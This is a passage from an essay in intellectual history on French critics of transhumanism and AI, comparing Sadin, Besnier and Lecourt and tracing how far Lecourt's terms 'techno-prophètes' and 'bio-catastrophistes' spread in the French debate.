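Lecourt paired his two camps because both believe in human omnipotence. Besnier's two groups share only a target, and the ecologists Kyrou describes deny omnipotence, since they insist on limits. Lecourt's charge would not apply to them, although he too came to count ecological activism among the threats to humanism. Besnier is harder to place because he warns of the end of the human, as a bio-catastrophist would, but asks for a change of attitude rather than the ban a bio-catastrophist would demand.

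### Sadin on machines that state the truth

Sadin is more interested in authority than in birth. In *Technocritique and its limits*, Sutherland (2025) follows his argument through four books published between 2013 and 2018. In *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), Sadin attributes to Silicon Valley a philosophy in which doubt, hesitation and errors of judgement are defects to correct, but he thinks they are part of what makes people free.

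Technological solutionism works as a business model by treating people as deficient by nature. Every gesture or relationship can then reveal a need, which a company can measure and sell a remedy for. Solutionism becomes a form of politics when the remedy replaces deliberation.

In *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), Sadin argues that AI systems now have the authority to state the truth about a situation, and that their verdicts come with an action to take. Díaz Rodríguez (2020), in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, a review of the Spanish translation, gives everyday examples of systems that tell people what to cook, which route to take, or what to do about their morning urine test. A more serious example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge may disagree with the score, but she then has to justify her hesitation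 despite the numerical estimate.

Sadin compares this with Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which people hand their right to violence to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. Under the "algorithmic Leviathan" they hand over their reasoning in return for efficiency, and nobody has asked for their consent.

The example of the judge also shows where the comparison fails, because someone chose the data, someone sold the program and a court bought it. Sutherland objects that Sadin credits Silicon Valley with a single purpose, when its firms compete for profit, and believes its boasts. But he grants that some of Sadin's predictions were good. In 2018 Sadin expected chatbots to become almost the only interface between people and reality, which is much more plausible now.

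### Giving up speech

In *Le désert de nous-mêmes*, Sadin (2025) turns to generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request. He expects three main consequences: a standardised pseudo-language will become dominant, nobody will know where an image came from, and machines will take over skilled work in services and culture.

Sadin's *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (2026, Spanish translation) begins with a fable. Nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders and competing with one another. One morning some of them announce a machine that will produce the songs, and nearly all the others adopt it at once, glad of the free time. Sadin believes people did the same after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and that the first thing they gave up was the ability to speak in their own name.

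In an interview with Libération (2025), he argued that a language model's word statistics lead it to repeat what people have already said, whereas humans speak by association and don't know exactly what they will say next. He calls the machine's language *thanatologos*, from the Greek words for death and speech. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is evidence against this account, as it was against Ganascia's. But Sadin's fear doesn't depend on the account, because people will be more tempted to stop writing as machines get better at it.

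Besnier and Sadin explain the temptation differently. Besnier follows Anders and blames shame. Sutherland points out that Sadin had already replaced shame in 2013 with a faith that technology will improve life without end. In his new book, Sadin blames comfort. Shame and comfort are both real motives. A student who orders an essay at midnight so they can go to bed is seeking comfort, but Jorion, who thought it pointless to compete with the next model, sounds much more like Anders's ashamed human.

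Sadin also claims that people never recover an ability once they have let it go, but his own fable counts against this. If nightingales learn their song rather than being born with it, young birds can learn it again as long as some older ones still sing.

Sadin says little about the singularity. None of the chapter titles in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* mentions it or transhumanism, and he mainly criticizes something he thinks has already begun. D'Addario (2020) quotes his remark that Fukuyama was wrong to place the end of history in 1989, because it is happening now through the general use of AI. Sadin does attack the wish to overcome human limits, which he calls "radical antihumanism". He also describes the technology industry's outlook as a "messianic utopianism", a faith that, in his view, drives the industry and has real effects.

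Lecourt would probably have called Sadin a bio-catastrophist of the computer, who accepts the prophets' estimate of the machine's power but condemns what they welcome. That is only partly fair, because Sadin insists that people can still stop what he describes.

### The counter-summit

In February 2025, while France was hosting a world summit on AI, opponents held a counter-summit in Paris. The publisher of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* credits Sadin with initiating it. Sadin devotes a chapter of the book to the counter-summit, directly after one called "The great illusion of regulation".

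Sadin had long favoured "concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts", as Sutherland quotes him, mostly acts of refusal at work, in schools and in the law. David Forest, a critic whom Sutherland cites, complained that this leaves people to look after their own affairs, which is close to what the technology companies want. A public counter-summit partly answers Forest's complaint because it is collective.

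Sadin objects to rules that permit these systems and then manage them, but not to law itself. According to Díaz Rodríguez, he called in 2018 for legislation to prohibit such systems, and in the new book he regrets that politicians did not call for an outright ban on generative AI. But only a state can enforce a ban, and Sadin says less about persuading states to act than about refusal.

### Limits, mastery and human nature

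Besnier and Sadin both praise finitude, but they differ on autonomy. Sadin asks people to accept uncertainty so that they can judge for themselves, and he defends a tradition of "mastery and full lucidity" in human action. Besnier thinks the craving for autonomy is what makes birth look like an insult. A transhumanist who wants to redesign her own body could quote Sadin on self-determination, but she would find no such support in Besnier.

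Lecourt denied that there is a fixed human nature, which weakens Sadin's position more than Besnier's. Sadin writes of a "natural right to use our subjectivity" and of aspects of the human being that nobody may take away. Besnier is more cautious. When Sophie Nerbonne of the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, asked him about a 1978 law under which computing must not harm human identity, he replied that thinkers were in disarray about what identity is and that the CNIL's approach still needed work. He defends a condition that humans share rather than a list of natural faculties. Lecourt could accept that condition as a fact and still ask which norms follow from it, because mortality alone doesn't determine what should be permitted.

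A woman whose colleague has lost his father asks a chatbot for a condolence letter, checks the name and sends it. None of the three discusses such a case, but applying their views to it shows how they differ.

Besnier would say that she has sent a signal in place of a sign. A death in the family called for a response from one mortal person to another, and hers was a reflex that got rid of her discomfort. A clumsy letter would have been better, and worth the effort even though no letter can bring the father back.

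Sadin would say that a woman who has a chatbot write her condolence letter has stopped speaking in her own name. The words are the ones most people use, and she will find the next letter harder to write herself. He would also notice that the chatbot decided what a decent person says to the bereaved.

Lecourt would deny that a woman who has a chatbot draft her condolence letter has betrayed human nature. People copied such letters from manuals and bought printed cards long before chatbots. He would ask which norm the new technique has unsettled. Here it is the assumption that whoever signs a letter chose its words. People might replace it with another norm, such as that a borrowed draft is acceptable if the sender adds a memory of the dead man. By the criterion Lecourt took from Diderot, the draft is good if it helps someone who is tongue-tied, or writing in a second language, to feel and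 say more, and bad if it lets her avoid thinking about her colleague at all.

Sadin's argument is the weakest of the three here, because condolences were already formulaic. Besnier explains best why the letter matters, and Lecourt is the only one who would help her decide what to do.

### Is there an essence to defend?

Sutherland mainly objects that Sadin measures technology against an ideal of full autonomy that no one has ever reached. By that standard any tool or institution counts as an obstacle, which makes it hard to say what is new about AI. Sadin can only tell people to purify themselves of technical influences, although they learn to think by technical means such as books, schools and methods of study. Sutherland shares much of Sadin's pessimism, but he wants critics to stop claiming that some human faculty is beyond automation and to explain why we should not automate certain activities.

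In a 2009 book, Sadin himself mocked thinkers who appeal to a "human" unchanged by history. Sutherland acknowledges this but finds that Sadin makes the same appeal in his later books. Sadin could build a better defence on the nightingales, since their gift comes from teaching and practice. If he kept to that point, he could stop appealing to natural right and argue that certain abilities are worth the effort of maintaining. He would then need evidence that people who delegate their writing lose the ability to write, but so far he relies mostly on reports of disorder in schools.

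Herbrechter's objection in *Dés/apprentissages* applies to any humanism, though he doesn't discuss Besnier or Sadin. He argues that humanists want to protect a human essence from dehumanisation but cannot say what it is. They tell people to become the humans they supposedly always were, and then have to teach them what being human means. They also took their universal human from colonial Europe, where women, slaves and non-white people were not counted as fully human.

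Yet Herbrechter also opposes transhumanism. In *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme* (2025), he calls deconstructing it the most urgent political programme, perhaps more urgent even than the climate crisis. His rejection of both humanism and transhumanism is good evidence for Kyrou. He appeals to the vulnerability and finitude that humans share with other living things, which is a problem for Besnier, since a fox is also born, vulnerable and mortal. Besnier can reply that finitude needn't be unique to humans to be worth defending, and that symbolic life accounts for what is unique to them. Herbrechter's own position is also open to objection, because he says only humans are capable of responsibility, and that looks a good deal like a human essence.

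The Belgian philosopher Hottois (2013) attacks finitude directly in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*. He argues that traditional humanists take account of history but hardly of evolution, so they expect progress only from education, better institutions and a better environment. He regards transhumanism, properly understood, as a progressive humanism that has incorporated Darwin's ideas. He reports the transhumanist argument that consolations for death made sense while nobody could do anything about it, but now discourage research that might save lives.

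Hottois also reports that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan answers people who call life a gift by saying that a gift requires a giver, and nature has none. Besnier might answer that he means an attitude towards what we didn't choose, and that this attitude doesn't require a giver. The argument about research is harder for him to answer, and he would have to say at what point medicine against ageing becomes a refusal of finitude.

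Hottois concedes that people could apply evolutionary thinking brutally and produce a barbarous posthuman world, so he wants transhumanists to keep values from the religious and humanist traditions. Nick Bostrom, whom he discusses at length, shares one of Besnier's worries. Bostrom fears that unchecked competition would eliminate art and other activities that people pursue for their own sake. He proposes a single power strong enough to protect them, either a democratic world government or a benevolent superintelligent machine. Such a machine would protect the useless poetry that Besnier defends, but it would also be the Leviathan that Sadin warns about.

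## How far Lecourt shaped the French debate

Besnier, Ganascia and Sadin all describe transhumanism, or the industry behind it, as a kind of faith. Lecourt had done so in 2003, before any of their books on the subject appeared, but this does not show that they got the idea from him. His influence could mean that he wrote about transhumanism before others in France did, or that later writers cited him, adopted his words, or took over his argument that hope and dread about technology are one theology. One of these can be true without the others, since an early book can go unread and people can pick up a word without having heard of its author.

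### How early he was

Lecourt's claim to have been early rests mainly on his own recollection. In the 2011 prologue, which Fridrichová quotes, he recalls that few people outside the United States knew the words "posthumanism" and "transhumanism" when he wrote the book.

Besnier says he discovered the first of these words in 1999, four years before Lecourt's book came out, when Peter Sloterdijk gave the lecture *Règles pour le parc humain* at an event about Heidegger's *Letter on Humanism*. Sloterdijk argued that humanism was out of date because twentieth-century history had made it untenable and because it had lost the medium that produced it, the books and letters through which an educated class shared and discussed the same texts. As Besnier understood him, people now needed a new system of values based on digital media. Much of the uproar in Germany was about Sloterdijk's remarks on breeding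 and selecting human beings, which Besnier leaves out of his summary.

According to Besnier, Habermas objected that following Sloterdijk would mean no longer defining the human being as a subject and accepting beings produced by technology, such as clones. Habermas could not see how a clone, programmed by someone else, would acquire the autonomy that defines us. Lecourt counted Habermas among his pessimists, so he was partly responding to a dispute already under way.

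French readers could follow that dispute before 2003. Sloterdijk's lecture came out in French translation in 2000, and Habermas's book on the future of human nature in 2002. According to Lambert, the lecture also prompted a book by the French philosopher Yves Michaud. The bibliography of Bourgois (2017), in *De l'humain au posthumain*, lists an article by Fukuyama that a French monthly published in summer 1999 as "La post-humanité est pour demain" (posthumanity is for tomorrow).

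Novelists wrote about the posthuman even earlier. Lambert quotes Maurice Dantec, who wrote in *Les Temps Modernes* in 1997 that an unprecedented "anthropological revolution" was coming, and whose characters in *Babylon Babies* discuss a "post-human mutation". Fridrichová notes that Lecourt left out artists and novelists, in whose work she thinks posthumanism took its first forms. She excuses the omission because art was not his field, but it matters for his claim to priority, because Lambert finds that in France the posthuman belonged mainly to literature and the visual arts.

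The word "transhumanism" predates this debate. Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti found that the French engineer Jean Coutrot was using it by the end of the 1930s, according to a lecture by the philosopher Olivier Rey that the Institut Diderot published in 2019.

Lecourt's remark is still roughly right about France, since a word can be little known to the public while some philosophers and novelists use it. It is wrong about the rest of the world, because Germany had already had its scandal, and Bostrom, a Swede, and Pearce, a Briton, had founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Lecourt was one of the first French philosophers to write a book on the subject, but he did not introduce it to France. In his 2011 article, he wrote that the wider debate had gone on in the same terms since the Heidelberg Appeal of 1992, in which eminent scientists, including some fifty Nobel laureates,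 denounced critics of science for an "obscurantist ideology".

Later writers did not always remember Lecourt as a pioneer. In *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?*, the journalist Guillebaud (2017) calls Besnier one of the first philosophers to take an interest in transhumanism. He also calls Dupuy one of the first in France to trace it to cybernetics, the science of control and communication developed in the 1940s. He doesn't mention Lecourt, which is surprising given the article's title.

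### Who cites him

The clearest citations come from academics. Lambert summarised and disputed Lecourt's argument in 2009. Bourgois, a political scientist at Bordeaux, lists the 2003 edition in his bibliography and credits Lecourt for the terms "biocatastrophistes" and "technoprophètes". Lambert published in a journal of the University of Kyushu in Japan, and Fridrichová wrote her review in Czech, so Lecourt also had readers outside France.

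The Institut Diderot has kept a press cutting of Moatti (2013), in *De la démocratie génétiquement modifiée*, which a monitoring service found by searching for Lecourt's name. Moatti's subject, however, is how the French far left sees science. The mention is evidence that Lecourt mattered in arguments about hostility to science, which he had been having for years, but it is little evidence of his influence on the debate about transhumanism.

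The evidence from the three critics is much thinner. Besnier gave his 2023 lecture at the institute that Lecourt had directed, and the published text has notes on Sloterdijk, Anders, Truong, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and a science-fiction novel by A. E. van Vogt. Besnier never mentions Lecourt, whose name appears only in the list of the institute's other publications at the back. If Besnier thought he owed Lecourt a great deal, this was an obvious place to acknowledge it. But the lecture is not a full record of his reading, and it doesn't show what he had read before he wrote *Demain les posthumains*.

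No link has turned up between Lecourt and either Ganascia or Sadin. A reference to Lecourt in one of their books could show that they had read him, but without one there is no good reason to say that he influenced them. Sadin's debts to other writers are sometimes visible. The title of his 2018 book, *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, is almost that of Jacques Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), but replaces technique with artificial intelligence. The similarity is obvious to anyone who knows Ellul's book, and a claim that Lecourt influenced Sadin or Ganascia would need comparable evidence.

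In January 2018, Deprez briefly surveyed the critics of transhumanism in *Humain, transhumain*, a review of a book by Hottois. He wrote that few people had yet analysed it philosophically and that those who had tried were very critical. He named Ganascia, Besnier and Sadin but not Lecourt, a philosopher who had published a book on the subject fifteen years earlier. The survey only introduced a review and did not need to be complete, so the omission is weak evidence about what the other three had read. It is better evidence about Lecourt's standing, since a well-informed reviewer could describe the French critics without mentioning him.

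Deprez's title also looks like a play on *Humain, posthumain*, but both titles could come from Nietzsche's *Human, All Too Human*, which is *Humain, trop humain* in French. So could the title Michaud had already given his book, *Humain, inhumain, trop humain*.

Lecourt's influence on younger scholars is also hard to establish. Crozatier's master's thesis, *Transhumanisme et héritage prométhéen* (2014), connects transhumanism with Prometheus, who appears in the title of Lecourt's earlier book *Prométhée, Faust, Frankenstein*. But Crozatier could have taken Prometheus from Anders, who wrote about "Promethean shame", or from Greek myth itself. By the time Dorthe wrote *Malédiction des objets absents*, a doctoral thesis on the transhumanist movement for the universities of Lausanne and Paris 1, the movement had become an established research topic. Lecourt may have had nothing to do with that,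 because Google's investments and Kurzweil's fame would have attracted researchers anyway.

### The spread of "techno-prophète"

The strongest evidence of Lecourt's influence is in vocabulary. Bourgois attributes the word "technoprophètes" to him. Someone may have used it earlier, and the compound is so easy to form that several people could have invented it independently. But no French example from before 2003 has been found, and later ones are easy to find.

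By April 2011 the word had reached Brazil. IHU Unisinos (2011), the website of an institute at a Jesuit university, introduced Guillebaud's new book *La Vie vivante* by saying that we had entered the era of the "tecnoprofetas". PUF had reissued Lecourt's book only in March, probably too late for Guillebaud to have used that edition. If he took the word from Lecourt, he probably found it in the 2003 edition or in the work of someone who had read it.

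Besnier also used the word, complaining in a 2013 article quoted by Bourgois that the hype of "today's technoprophets" had accustomed people to expect the impossible. This is the closest thing to evidence of Lecourt's influence in any of the three critics, but it is weak, because Besnier doesn't credit Lecourt in the quoted sentence and could have picked the word up from Guillebaud or from conversation.

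By 2017 the term "techno-prophets" seemed to be no longer credited to anyone. Guillebaud wrote of the people "we have got into the habit of calling techno-prophets" and gave Kurzweil as his example. By putting it that way, he assumed that readers already knew the term and didn't need to be told where it came from. This usually happens to successful coinages, and it makes Lecourt's influence hard to measure.

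Lecourt's term "biocatastrophistes" caught on less than its counterpart. Bourgois calls the opponents of enhancement "bioconservateurs" throughout and uses "biocatastrophistes" only once, as Lecourt's name for them. The surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre had already used "bioconservateurs" in the title of a 2012 article about their quarrel with transhumanists. Even Lambert, who was working from Lecourt's book, wrote of "what Lecourt calls bio-conservatism".

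Replacing "catastrophist" with "conservative" loses part of Lecourt's meaning. Prophets and catastrophists both announce how things will end, whereas a conservative only wants to keep something. With the new label, the two camps look like ordinary opponents who disagree about medicine, and their names no longer reflect Lecourt's claim that they resemble each other.

### Lecourt at the Institut Diderot

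Lecourt had more ways to reach an audience than most philosophers. According to *LECOURT Dominique*, a biographical notice, he became director general of the Institut Diderot in October 2009 and had also chaired the supervisory board of PUF, the publisher of *Humain, posthumain*. Fridrichová adds that he edited a PUF series on science, history and society. Because he held these posts at PUF, a paperback reissue of the book is weaker evidence than usual that it kept its readers.

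At the institute, Lecourt could bring the subject to doctors, lawyers, insurers and journalists. By 2019 its booklets included Étienne Klein on nanotechnology and the future of man, Moatti on anti-science, and Jean Leonetti on bioethics. Rey's lecture on transhumanism appeared in the same series, with a foreword by Lecourt.

In the foreword, Lecourt mentioned neither *Humain, posthumain* nor the techno-prophets and bio-catastrophists. He repeated the half of his old argument that called the doctrine behind transhumanism absolute "scientism", but left out the half about catastrophism. Instead he took a position that he might have found rather catastrophist in 2003. He warned that the definition of a human being was in danger, asked what would remain of the humanism of the Enlightenment, and said that some people were already working on replacing us with conscious artificial intelligences.

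Rey didn't follow Lecourt either, as his explanation was about business rather than theology. He thought the most spectacular promises, such as immortality and mind uploading, were not serious and served to win reluctant people's consent to ever more technology in their lives. He gave the example of Google's health subsidiary, Verily, which planned to sequence the genomes of 10,000 people and monitor them for at least four years, partly through a watch full of sensors. The benefits might be real but modest, he said, and in exchange people would live under permanent surveillance.

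Rey also expected shortages, climate change and financial crises to interrupt technological growth, and suspected that the infrastructure would collapse before it could produce augmented humans. Lecourt had criticised such predictions for years, yet he published Rey's with a sympathetic foreword. This suggests that he ran the institute to encourage debate rather than to promote his own ideas.

In the discussion after Rey's lecture, the physicist Pierre Papon asked why specialists did not speak out against transhumanist claims that had no scientific basis. He gave Ganascia as an example of one who had. Neither Papon nor Rey mentioned "Humain, posthumain", although Lecourt was the institute's director. The audience may have taken the book for granted, but it is still hard to find evidence that Lecourt's argument influenced the debate, even at his own institute.

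### Whether anyone took over his argument

Bourgois, who credits Lecourt most clearly, uses his names for the two camps in a way that Lecourt would have disliked. He says that the shape of tomorrow's world depends largely on the clash between these camps, which hold "two visions" of man and the world. Lecourt had argued that the two visions were fundamentally the same.

Guillebaud went further in the same direction. Writing as a Christian defending finitude, he used Lecourt's word "techno-prophètes" as a term of attack. He cited the jurist and psychoanalyst Pierre Legendre, who warned of a "post-Hitlerian" society in which improved humans would make everyone else subhuman. Lecourt would have called this bio-catastrophism, the position of one of the two camps he had meant "techno-prophètes" to criticise. Guillebaud also presented Christianity as the natural source of resistance to transhumanism,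 because it honours the body and holds that all people are equal, whereas Lecourt had traced the prophets' idea of time to Christianity itself.

The religious reading had sources other than Lecourt. Asked about transhumanism and God, Rey called the movement's relation to the divine gnostic and cited the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who in 1952 had described modernity as a growth of gnosticism. But Rey denied that transhumanism was a religion. He borrowed a comparison from Arendt, who said that using the heel of her shoe to drive in a nail didn't make it a hammer. Likewise, a movement can reuse parts of religion, or serve some of its functions, without being a religion. This is a good objection to Lecourt, though Rey made it without referring to him.

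Two later arguments come closer to Lecourt's. After Besnier's lecture, Comte-Sponville, who by then held Lecourt's old post, said that transhumanists and many ecologists were opposites who had antihumanism in common, since posthumanists and some ecologists both expect humanity to disappear and welcome it. He had appeared with Lecourt in an Institut Diderot booklet on political correctness, so he very probably knew Lecourt's ideas. But Comte-Sponville's two camps think too little of human beings, whereas Lecourt's overestimate human power.

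The closest match is in Deprez's review. Hottois had refused to read transhumanism as a story about the end of time, because the improvement it seeks has no fixed goal or final stage. Deprez replied that Kurzweil predicts immortal humans for 2045 and Bostrom warns that a superintelligence could destroy humanity fairly soon. He asked how either differed from a utopian's vision or a believer's prophecy. He thus treats a hope and a fear as the same kind of statement, almost exactly as Lecourt had in 2003. But Deprez doesn't mention Lecourt, and anyone comparing Kurzweil and Bostrom could think of the same question.
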